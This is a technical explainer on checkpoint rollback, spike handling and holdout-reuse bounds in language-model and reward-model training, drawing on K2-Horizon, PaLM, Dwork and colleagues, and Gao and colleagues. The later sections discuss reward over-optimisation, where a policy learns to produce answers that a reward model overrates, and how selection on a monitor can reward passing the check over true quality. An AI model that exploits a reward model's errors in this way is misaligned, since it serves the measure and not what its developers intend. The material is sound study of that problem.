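*K2-Horizon* reports spike and rollback counts for all six of its models. It calls a return to the latest checkpoint a restart, and the table counts a return as a rollback only if it goes back more than 250 updates. "Kept" spikes are in the final model's history, and "discarded" spikes are on branches the team abandoned.

| Model and phase | Updates | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback |
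|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion weights | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

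Most models went through many spikes without needing a rollback. The 3.7-billion-weight model had 225 spikes in its final history and one rollback. In the first phase of the largest model's training, half of the spikes that remained in its history lasted four updates or fewer, too short for the monitor's ten-update test.

The largest model was much less stable. In its first phase, 69% of all spikes were on discarded branches, compared with 35% in its second. When a run rolled back and spiked again at the same update, the team counted both spikes, so one recurring failure could add many to the total. The percentages therefore don't show what share of separate spikes rollback prevented.

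The record shows that rollback let a very expensive run continue past failures that might have ended it. Nobody trained a second copy of the largest model without rollbacks, so how much they improved the final model is unknown. The team usually had a reason to roll back, since 35 of the largest model's 40 rollbacks followed a spike.

The later mid-training stages, which mostly used lower learning rates, had three rollbacks in 57,000 updates, about the same rate as the second phase of pretraining. But the longest rollback went back only 1,249 updates, and nearly all the spikes were barely above the threshold.

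### The loop near update 199,500

One failure happened near the end of the first phase, when the loss jumped at about update 199,555. The program resumed ten times from the checkpoint at update 199,500, which is the one the formula in *K2-V2* prescribes. Six of the attempts reached update 199,538, and in five of those the loss spiked within the next few updates.

An engineer then restarted from update 196,000, and training got past the trouble. Spikes soon appeared again near updates 199,860 and 199,900, and then near 200,520. This time the program resumed from update 200,500 more than forty times, but training got past the spikes only after it restarted from update 200,000.

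The monitor did not limit how many times a run could resume from the same checkpoint. The developers say this was deliberate, because repeated failures at one checkpoint draw the attention of an engineer, who can then decide how far to go back. That is reasonable for a flagship run that people are watching. An unattended reward-model run would repeat the same updates until someone noticed, so it needs a limit on retries.

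A program could also go back further by itself. One simple scheme tries the latest checkpoint first, then checkpoints 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 intervals earlier. From update 199,500, its sixth attempt would start at update 195,500, slightly before the point that worked. From update 200,500, its third attempt would start at update 200,000, where the engineer's rollback succeeded. This requires keeping older checkpoints. Two checkpoints 1,000 updates apart, as in *SOLAR*, would not go back far enough for the first of these rollbacks.

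### Skipping the data around a spike

*PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) popularized another remedy, which is to go back about 100 updates and skip the data around the spike. Google's developers did this each of the roughly 20 times the loss spiked while they were training the PaLM language model. Meta's developers lowered the learning rate instead when training OPT, a model from the same year.

When the PaLM team trained on the skipped batches from other checkpoints, there was no spike, so they did not conclude that the data were bad. The failure apparently required both particular data and a particular state of the model.

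More recent experiments give reason to doubt that skipping batches solves the problem. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained small language models at deliberately high learning rates. They skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent average, and returned the optimiser to its state one or two updates earlier. This only postponed the instability, and more spikes followed.

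They also looked for the text that caused the spikes. In one spike, the loss on a single prediction was 610. Replacing the last word before it with a comma lowered the loss to 12.7, and other small changes had a similar effect. Such examples would be hard to filter out in advance, because the same token is harmless in a slightly different context. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned more slowly.

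These results don't directly contradict PaLM's, because the PaLM team went back about 100 updates and Chen and colleagues went back only one or two. If the instability had been building up for dozens of updates, going back further may have helped PaLM more than skipping the data did. The loop in the *K2-Horizon* run fits this explanation, since restarts from the nearby checkpoint kept failing while an older one worked. But none of these projects compared skipping the data with keeping it from the same checkpoint, so the two effects are hard to separate.

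Skipping data has a further drawback in reward-model training. A high loss often means that an annotator disagreed with the majority, and those labels carry information about how certain the model should be. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators prefer one answer and the rule discards 5 of the 25 opposing labels because of their high loss. The best predicted probability for the preferred answer on the remaining data is then 79% instead of 75%. Postponing the data, as the Ling team did, avoids this bias.

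### Slow divergences and unsafe checkpoints

Chen and colleagues also studied a slower failure, which they call a time-bomb spike. A run looks normal for most of its length, then the loss stops improving and rises without recovering. In one pair of runs with 404 million weights, the losses were almost identical for most of training, but the run with the higher learning rate eventually failed.

The cause is in the layer that gives every word in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change the model's predictions in exact arithmetic. For any training example, the gradients of the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the layer's average weights unchanged. Adam can change them because it divides each gradient by a running average of that gradient's size. Suppose three words have gradients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8, which add up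 to zero. If Adam divides them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, they become 1, 3 and −1, which add up to 3. All the logits can then drift in one direction.

As the logits grow, 16-bit rounding affects them as it does reward scores with a large offset, and the errors increase until the loss diverges. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the precision of the final layer in models with 28 million weights. Models that stored and computed that layer in 16 bits diverged first, those that stored it in 32 bits but computed in 16 diverged later, and those that used 32 bits for both remained stable with all five random seeds. This is good evidence that rounding contributes to the failure, since the drift occurred at every precision but caused divergence only at the lower ones.

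Rollback is poorly suited to this kind of failure because the logits grow for a long time before the loss rises, so the latest checkpoint probably contains almost the same fault as the failed model. Returning to it would only delay the next divergence, and a much older checkpoint would start drifting again under the same settings. The remedies that worked in these experiments removed the cause, and included a 32-bit final layer, a penalty on large logits, and replacing Adam in the final layer with gradient descent with momentum.

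A reward model can drift in a similar way. Its loss depends on the difference between two answers' vectors, but Adam can turn an update along that difference into one that also changes the average score. Suppose all answers share the component (1, 1) and a pair differs by (1, −1). A plain gradient step along (1, −1) doesn't change the shared component's score. If Adam divides the first coordinate by 2, the step becomes (0.5, −1) and lowers that score by 0.5 times the step size.

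The drift is unlikely to become dangerous in most reward-model runs, because a reward model usually trains for only a few thousand updates. The 28-million-weight models trained for about 122,000 updates and the 404-million-weight models for about 732,000, at learning rates chosen to provoke instability. Still, recording the largest absolute score at each checkpoint would let the rule reject a checkpoint whose scores have already drifted.

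### Evidence from smaller training runs

There appears to be no published comparison of otherwise identical reward-model training runs with and without rollback. Zhu and colleagues found that restoring the best checkpoint after each epoch helped their label-smoothing method, but this rollback was part of a larger procedure.

The closest controlled comparison comes from *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), in which Hu, Xiao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 8 billion weights on legal tasks. They added one auxiliary reward at a time to the main reward. When the best development score had improved too little over four evaluations, the program dropped the current auxiliary reward, restored the best checkpoint since that reward was added, and introduced the next reward. The rollback restored the weights, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, but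 training continued with a different reward, so the run did not repeat itself.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.7667 |
| Main reward only | 0.7684 |
| All rewards together, no rollback | 0.7671 |
| Rewards dropped in turn, no rollback | 0.7718 |
| Rewards dropped in turn, with rollback | 0.7786 |

Rollback accounts for more than half of the total gain, but the difference of 0.0068 is small enough that random variation could matter. The runs may also have used different amounts of computation, because the rollback reset the count of completed updates and discarded updates therefore did not use up the training budget. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs extra training and evaluation.

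*Pioneer Agent* (2026) applies rollback to whole rounds of fine-tuning. Its system looks for a small model's errors, adds training data to correct them, and restores the previous model if the new one fails a regression check. In one case, adding 17 examples targeted at a classifier's two remaining errors lowered its accuracy from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the system restored the earlier version. In another, it rejected five successive attempts to improve a model with more data, larger adapters or lower learning rates. The same approach would suit a reward model that receives new labels in batches, provided the test set stays separate from the labels that prompted each round.

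### Restarting a short run

Reward-model runs are very short compared with pretraining. Coste and colleagues trained theirs for five epochs of 359 updates, or 1,795 in total. The first stage of training *Command A*'s reward model used 4 million samples, which comes to about 3,900 updates. The deepest rollback of the largest *K2-Horizon* model went back by more updates than that entire stage contained.

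Restarting from the beginning is therefore a realistic alternative. Suppose a spike occurs at update s and a rollback would repeat r updates. If the rollback fails with probability q and the developer then restarts anyway, the expected amount of repeated work is r + qs, compared with s for an immediate restart. Rollback saves computation if

q < 1 − r/s.

If a spike occurs at update 2,000 and training is rolled back 200 updates, rollback repeats fewer updates on average than restarting from scratch unless it fails more than 90% of the time. But it can save at most 1,800 updates, less than half of a 3,900-update run. In the *K2-Horizon* run, restarting from scratch near update 199,500 would have meant repeating almost 200,000 updates on a far larger model.

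A rollback system is worth building and testing only if that modest saving outweighs the work. A restart also removes any hidden damage in the checkpoint and lets the developer use a lower learning rate from the start. The whole model then trains under one set of conditions, which makes it easier to compare with other runs. Restarting discards the least training when a spike comes early. Early spikes may be common in runs whose learning rate decays. In *K2-Horizon*'s smallest model, the only one whose learning rate decayed throughout pretraining, 91% of the spikes fell in the first 40% of training.

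For most reward models, it therefore makes sense to restart after the first serious spike and reserve rollback for large models or long runs. *Command A*'s second stage had fewer samples than the first but much smaller batches, so it took about 21,900 updates. If a stage like that fails early, the developer can restart from the first stage's final checkpoint with a lower learning rate.

A small rise in validation loss is a poor reason to stop training early or roll back. Coste and colleagues trained a set of 44-million-parameter reward models on clean labels. The model with the highest validation loss did not suffer from over-optimisation, while some with lower losses did. Rolling back to a slightly lower loss would not have made those models safer to train against.

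## What a rollback rule can guarantee for a reward model

Some reward-model runs are long enough to make rollback worthwhile, and their developers need to know what the rule can promise. One promise requires no assumptions about the model or the data. Suppose the program measures the loss on the same held-out pairs at every check and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest value so far. If L̂(w_t) is the measured loss at check t, the loss of the kept checkpoint is

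M_t = min(M_{t−1}, L̂(w_t)),

which can never rise.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of weights, even random ones, so it is not evidence that training works. It also applies only to those held-out pairs. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how far held-out accuracy can be from true accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features, and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst found the features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, selected the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them into a classifier by majority vote. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples.

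Running a rollback rule usually reveals much less about the held-out set than this analyst learned. But Dwork and colleagues list checking a stopping condition among the ways people reuse held-out data, and the same problem applies.

### A trigger built from paired differences

Comparing two checkpoints pair by pair removes much of the noise in held-out loss. For each held-out pair i, let δᵢ be its loss at the new checkpoint minus its loss at a reference checkpoint. The rule triggers a rollback if

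(1/n) Σ δᵢ > 3 × SD(δ) / √n,

where n is the number of pairs and SD(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences. With 2,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.0067 and the threshold is 0.02. (An earlier example used a deviation of 0.1, which suits checkpoints that are closer together.) If the rule treated the two average losses as coming from different pairs, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.0158 and the threshold 0.047.

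If the average difference is normally distributed, it exceeds three standard errors about 0.135% of the time when the new checkpoint is no worse than the reference. Over 40 checks, the chance of a false rollback is therefore at most 40 × 0.135%, or 5.4%. Adding the probabilities gives a valid upper limit even if the checks are correlated.

The high threshold makes the trigger slow to fire. At a single check, it detects a true rise of 0.03 about 93% of the time, a rise of 0.02 half the time, and a rise of 0.01 only 7% of the time. In the eight-check run used earlier to compare stopping rules, the held-out loss rose from 0.596 to 0.619, and this trigger would fire only at the last check. Halving the threshold to 0.01 at the same false-alarm rate would require about 8,100 held-out pairs. For slow overfitting, it is easier to let the run continue and choose an earlier checkpoint afterwards.

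The 5% limit also depends on how the developer chooses the reference. The obvious choice, the checkpoint with the lowest loss so far on the same 2,000 pairs, probably owes part of its low loss to luck. With that reference, if 40 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false rollback is at least about one in four. Choosing the reference on a separate set of pairs restores the 5% limit, because luck on one set does not carry over to the other.

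Pairs that share a prompt cause a similar problem. Suppose the 2,000 pairs come from 500 prompts with four pairs each, and the differences within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The true standard error is then 0.0092, so a threshold of 0.02 is only 2.2 standard errors, and the limit on the chance of a false rollback over 40 checks rises to 59%. The developer can avoid this by averaging the differences within each prompt and calculating the standard error from the 500 averages.

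### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

If 40 checkpoints are equally good and have independent measurement errors, the highest measured accuracy is on average about 2.2 standard errors above the true accuracy. With a true accuracy of 72% and 2,000 pairs, one standard error is 1.0 percentage point, so the top-scoring checkpoint would appear to have an accuracy of about 74.2%.

Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this bias. In the paired example, the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their differences have one of 0.30, which implies a correlation of 0.82 between checkpoints. The shared part of the error affects every checkpoint equally, so it doesn't change which one is selected. The rest makes the selected checkpoint's loss look about 0.010 too low, compared with 0.024 if the errors were independent. The 0.010 bias is still five times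 the gain of 0.002 between checks 3 and 5 of the eight-check run.

Choosing among equally good checkpoints does no harm in itself, but reporting the winner's measured loss as its expected loss on new pairs does mislead. When the checkpoints really differ, part of the apparent advantage is real. Gao and colleagues give a formula for this in their analysis of reward models. If the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed,

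expected true advantage = apparent advantage × V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of the true values and N the variance of the errors. Suppose the checkpoints' true losses have a standard deviation of 0.005 and the unshared errors one of 0.0047. A checkpoint that looks 0.010 better than average is then, on average, only about 0.005 better. Choosing it is still the right decision, but the developer needs other pairs to find out how good it is.

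### Counting the possible histories

The normal approximation describes typical errors. A stricter bound is available for accuracy, because each held-out pair contributes either 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded values, limits the chance that the measured and true accuracy of one checkpoint differ by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). For k checkpoints, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, add up the chances and obtain

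P(any error exceeds ε) ≤ 2k e^(−2nε²).

With 40 checkpoints, 2,000 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, ε is √(ln(1,600)/4,000), or 4.3 percentage points. With 95% confidence, all 40 measured accuracies are within 4.3 points of their true values, so the bound covers whichever checkpoint the developer picks.

The guarantee requires checkpoints that do not depend on the held-out pairs. A run that trains to the end regardless of its held-out results meets this condition. A run with a rollback rule does not, because its weights at check 30 depend on whether it was rolled back at check 20, and that decision depended on the held-out pairs.

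The solution is to count every run that could have happened. Fix the training data, the random seed and the rule for changing settings after a rollback. The only thing the run then learns from the held-out set is a sequence of answers, each either "continue" or "roll back". If the rule allows at most two rollbacks in 40 checks, the number of possible sequences is

1 + 40 + (40 × 39)/2 = 821.

Each of the 821 sequences leads to at most 40 checkpoints, for a total of at most 32,840. In principle, the developer could train all of them without looking at the held-out pairs, so the inequality applies to the whole collection. Setting k to 32,840 gives an error of 5.9 points. The real run follows one of these sequences, so the inequality covers all of its checkpoints.

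Other limits on rollbacks give different errors:

| What the run learns from 40 checks | Possible histories | Largest error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4.3 points |
| Continue or roll back, at most one rollback | 41 | 5.3 points |
| Continue or roll back, at most two rollbacks | 821 | 5.9 points |
| Continue or roll back, at most five rollbacks | 760,099 | 7.2 points |
| Continue or roll back, no cap | About 1.1 trillion | 9.4 points |
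| The exact accuracy at every check | About 10¹³² | 28 points |

Capping the number of rollbacks works because a long series of "continue" answers carries little information about the held-out set. If the run rolls back only twice, the checks at which it did so account for all the information it has received from that set. The last row applies when an engineer reads the exact accuracy after every check and adjusts the settings by hand. The engineer may do nothing harmful, but the bound has to allow for a different reaction to every possible accuracy value.

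The trigger can use the Bradley-Terry loss, because the argument relies only on counting the trigger's answers, but the bound is still on accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the loss because the loss on a single pair has no upper limit. Capping each pair's loss at 3 would make it apply, but the error would be 0.18, which is larger than the entire useful drop in loss from 0.693 to 0.562 in the earlier example with noisy labels.

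Even the accuracy bound is fairly loose. A measured accuracy of 72% guarantees only that the true accuracy is at least 66.1%, and narrowing the error to 2 points would take about 17,600 pairs. The false-alarm limit also weakens after the first rollback, because later comparisons depend on the trigger's past results. Covering every comparison in all 821 histories would raise the threshold from three standard errors to about 4.7, or 0.031.

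### Reusable held-out sets and leaderboards

The counting argument comes from Dwork and colleagues. Their algorithm SparseValidate answers yes-or-no questions about a held-out set and stops after a fixed number of "yes" answers. A "yes" usually means that a model has failed a check, and for a rollback rule it means a rollback. They prove that if a bad outcome has probability at most p for any question fixed in advance, then its probability for a question chosen in response to earlier answers is at most p times the number of possible histories.

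Another of their algorithms, Thresholdout, can also return numbers. It compares a model's average result on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. But the experiment used less strict settings than the proof requires, so the theorem does not guarantee this success.

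Blum and Hardt studied public leaderboards, where competitors submit models repeatedly and see their scores on hidden labels. Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the Ladder repeats the previous best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.02 a competitor can see at most about 50 improvements, however many models they submit.

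To test it, they simulated a competitor who submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. On a leaderboard that publishes precise scores, k guesses scored on n labels raise the combined model's score by an amount proportional to √(k/n), although the model remains useless on new data. Under the Ladder, the false gain was roughly proportional to √(log k / n). With 40 guesses and 2,000 labels, and ignoring constants, the false gain is about 14 percentage points on the precise leaderboard and 4 under the Ladder.

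Real competitors may overfit much less. When Blum and Hardt recomputed a contest from 1,785 real submissions, the Ladder barely changed the top of the ranking because little overfitting had occurred. They suggest one reason is that someone who uses the held-out set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect already using the Ladder. The same reasoning applies to checkpoint selection.

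A version of the Ladder without a fixed margin uses the same paired comparison as the rollback trigger, but accepts an improvement of just one standard error. Blum and Hardt call this test mainly heuristic, since it doesn't correct for repeated testing or for submissions that depend on earlier scores. Their general theorem also gives little practical assurance at this scale, allowing an error of more than 30 points with 2,000 pairs, 40 checks and a margin of 0.02. The bound for two rollbacks is much tighter because the rule reveals much less information.

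A held-out set also becomes unreliable sooner when several runs share it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. A developer who trains ten reward models, each designed in response to the last, is in a similar position. If every run has 40 checks and at most two rollbacks, and the developer learns only where those rollbacks occurred, the error bound for 2,000 pairs rises from 5.9 to 13.9 points. Bringing it back to 5.9 would take about 10,900 pairs.

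### One complete rule

The following rule combines these precautions. The example run trains on 64 pairs per update for 3,000 updates, with a check every 75 updates. It is limited to 40 checks, including those on branches that the rule later discards.

1. Before training, divide 6,000 held-out pairs by prompt into a trigger set, a selection set and a test set of 2,000 pairs each. Write down the threshold, the limit on rollbacks and the change to make after each one.
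2. At every check, save the full training state and measure the rescaled loss on the selection set. If this is the lowest so far, make the new checkpoint the reference.
3. Otherwise, compare the new checkpoint with the reference on the trigger set, pair by pair. Use the scale factors found on the selection set, so that uniform overconfidence does not cause a rollback.
4. The first time the average difference exceeds three standard errors, return to the reference, halve the learning rate and reshuffle the remaining training data.
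5. The second time, go back to four checks before the reference and halve the learning rate again. Suspend the trigger until the run catches up with the reference.
6. The third time, end the run.
7. When the run ends, choose the checkpoint with the lowest rescaled loss on the selection set, including any from discarded branches. Apply its scale factor permanently.
8. Score the chosen checkpoint once on the test set and report that result.

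A run under this rule might go as follows, with the deviation of the differences staying at 0.30:

| Check | Update | Average difference on trigger set | Standard errors | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900 | None | None | Becomes the reference |
| 14 | 1,050 | 0.034 | 5.1 | Return to update 900 |
| 24 | 1,650 | None | None | Becomes the reference |
| 27 | 1,875 | 0.012 | 1.8 | Continue |
| 31 | 2,175 | 0.023 | 3.4 | Return to update 1,350 |
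| 38 | 1,875 | None | None | Becomes the reference |
| 40 | 2,025 | 0.004 | 0.6 | End the run and keep check 38 |

At check 27, a rule without a threshold would have rolled back because of an ordinary fluctuation. The final branch contains 2,025 updates, and rolling back discarded another 975, almost a third of the total.

The log should record those discarded branches, with the checkpoint, random seed, measured difference, threshold and subsequent change for each rollback. Someone who saw only the final branch would see a smooth run and underestimate how unstable the settings were. They also could not calculate the error bound, which depends on the number of checks and the rollback limit.

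The separate test set gives a better estimate than the bound. If the chosen checkpoint scores 72% on 2,000 pairs that no earlier decision depended on, the usual 95% margin is about 2 points. If a developer dislikes the result and goes back for another checkpoint, the test set has been used for selection, and the developer needs new pairs to get an unbiased estimate.

A spike monitor that uses only the training loss can run alongside this rule and check every update. Its rollbacks give no information about the held-out pairs, so they don't count towards the limit of two. The monitor needs its own retry limit to avoid the kind of loop that delayed K2-Horizon.

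The rule requires extra computation. Scoring 4,000 pairs at each of 40 checks takes 160,000 evaluations. If an evaluation takes a third of the compute of training on a pair, this adds about 28% to the run's compute. Checking half as often would halve the added compute and lower the chance of a false rollback.

Holding out 6,000 pairs also removes them from the training data, and longer training may not make up for the loss. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model for four epochs instead of one, its results didn't change, but one epoch on four times as much data gave substantially better results. They also found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A developer with only 8,000 pairs should therefore not hold out 6,000, and would do better to drop the trigger set, watch the training loss for spikes, and keep smaller sets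 for selection and testing.

### Faults that pass the monitor

A rollback rule rejects each branch that fails its test, until a branch passes or no retries remain. A branch that passes may be sound, or it may have faults that the monitor does not detect.

Suppose that under some unstable settings, 15% of branches are sound, 80% have a fault that the monitor catches nine times out of ten, and 5% have a fault that it never catches. If the rule rolls back and retries until a branch passes, the chance of ending with a sound branch rises from 15% to 54%. But the chance of ending with the undetectable fault more than triples, from 5% to 18%.

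With a limit of two rollbacks, 37% of such runs would fail three times and end. This is useful for the developer to know, because it is better to change such unstable settings. An unlimited rule would hide the problem by eventually finding a branch that passes. A different kind of test at the end, such as best-of-n sampling with a language model, could reveal faults that the monitor missed.

A late 2022 post by LawrenceC is about shard theory, a research programme on how rewards shape the values of trained agents. In the comments, one participant imagined developers who train an agent on an imperfect reward and stop early to prevent over-optimisation. The developers would presumably stop when some second measure was high. The participant thought this process still selects for the sum of the two measures, so early stopping amounts to training on a different objective.

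Another participant disagreed, arguing that the gradients come only from the first measure and so don't push the weights towards a high value of the second. Stopping also involves few choices. If a developer trains 12 agents from different random seeds and uses the second measure to pick one, the result carries very little information about that measure, too little to count as meaningful selection for the sum of the two measures.

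The second position is closer to the truth for an ordinary stopping rule. Choosing one of 12 runs conveys at most log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits. If the second measure varies independently and normally between runs, the chosen run is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and it can't be better than the best of the 12. Gradient descent on the sum has no such limit, since thousands of updates can move the weights towards a higher sum.

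But the first participant is right about the direction of the effect, and rollback strengthens it, because training continues from the chosen branch and later choices build on earlier ones. With at most two rollbacks, 40 checks allow 821 possible histories, or 9.7 bits, while without a limit they can convey up to 40 bits. A rollback rule with a low cap is therefore still much closer to early stopping than to training on the monitor. That difference becomes much weaker if there is no cap and an engineer adjusts the settings until the monitor's score improves.

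A third participant proposed settling the question by experiment. Two small reward models would learn from different samples of a "gold" model's labels. One would train the agent and the other would decide when to stop. Comparing this with other uses of the same labels would show which use gives the highest gold score. The experiment could also try a rollback rule with different limits to test how quickly the selection pressure grows.

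### Answers that the held-out pairs do not contain

All these bounds assume that new pairs come from the same distribution as the held-out pairs. A language model trained on the reward breaks this assumption because it learns to write whatever scores highly.

Suppose a reward model gives very high scores to a strange kind of answer that the original language model writes once in 10,000 attempts. A trigger set of 2,000 pairs contains 4,000 answers, so there is a 67% chance that it includes no answers of this kind. If one appears and adds 10 to the loss on its pair, the average loss rises by only 0.005, a quarter of the trigger's threshold. A final test set of the same size would be no better at detecting the problem.

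Optimisation finds such answers much more easily. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 60,000. With that many attempts at one prompt, the language model would almost certainly write the strange answer at least once, and the reward model would pick it. Reinforcement learning could make the language model write such answers nearly every time, which would require a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at least ln 10,000, or 9.2, from the original model. The divergence for best-of-60,000 is about 10, so this is within the range Gao and colleagues tested.

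Their 2022 experiments used language models and reward models from the GPT-3 family. With s again for the square root of the divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R = s(α − β log s).

The gold score peaks at s = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling. Larger reward models and more data improved the gold score. Coste and colleagues caution that scaling up isn't always feasible, because reward models are usually built on language models that require extensive pretraining.

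The kind of error assumed in the formula for apparent advantage cannot explain the fall. Under the formula's assumptions, a higher measured score always means a higher expected true score, though the increase is smaller. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that something else must contribute, such as errors that are distributed differently. This matters when choosing a rollback rule, because a larger held-out set reduces sampling errors but not systematic errors on answers it doesn't contain.

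Held-out loss appears to carry some information about robustness. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. But Coste and colleagues observed an exception, so lower held-out loss is best treated as a reason to test a checkpoint further.

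Limiting the language model's training is another defence. Gao and colleagues added a penalty on the divergence from the original model and found that it affected the gold score much as early stopping does. The score levelled off sooner, but was no higher at any given divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. A developer can use either method to stay below the point where the gold score falls, but neither corrects the reward model.

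### Collecting new labels as the language model changes

Correcting the reward model requires labels for the answers the language model has begun to write. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new preference pairs from the latest language model, retrain the reward model on them, and train the language model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works over four rounds.

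In each round, a language model with 410 million weights wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion weights labelled the pairs in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 70 or 160 million weights, on these labels, then used the smaller models to train the language model for 6,000 steps. They ran almost every variant with eight random seeds.

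They compared training the reward model on only the latest preference pairs, on all pairs so far, and on a fixed-size sample drawn from every round. Using all pairs gave by far the best results, but training the reward model then takes more compute with every round. They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their weights, or taking the lowest score.

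The reward models became more robust from round to round, and the gold scores rose. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every design. Since all the models were small and the judge was a reward model, these results may not show how many rounds a larger system would need.

Wolf and colleagues also compared starting each round with the language model from the previous round, a mixture of earlier weights, or the original model. Returning to the original was the most robust. The other two kept more of what the model had learned, but often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round. Returning to the original is a form of rollback, applied to the language model after the reward model has improved.

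A reward model trained over several rounds also needs new held-out pairs in each round. The old pairs can still show whether the model has become worse at judging earlier answers, but a trigger that uses only old pairs will miss errors on new answers. New pairs also reset the count of histories if the developer sets them aside before training, because no earlier rollback has depended on them.
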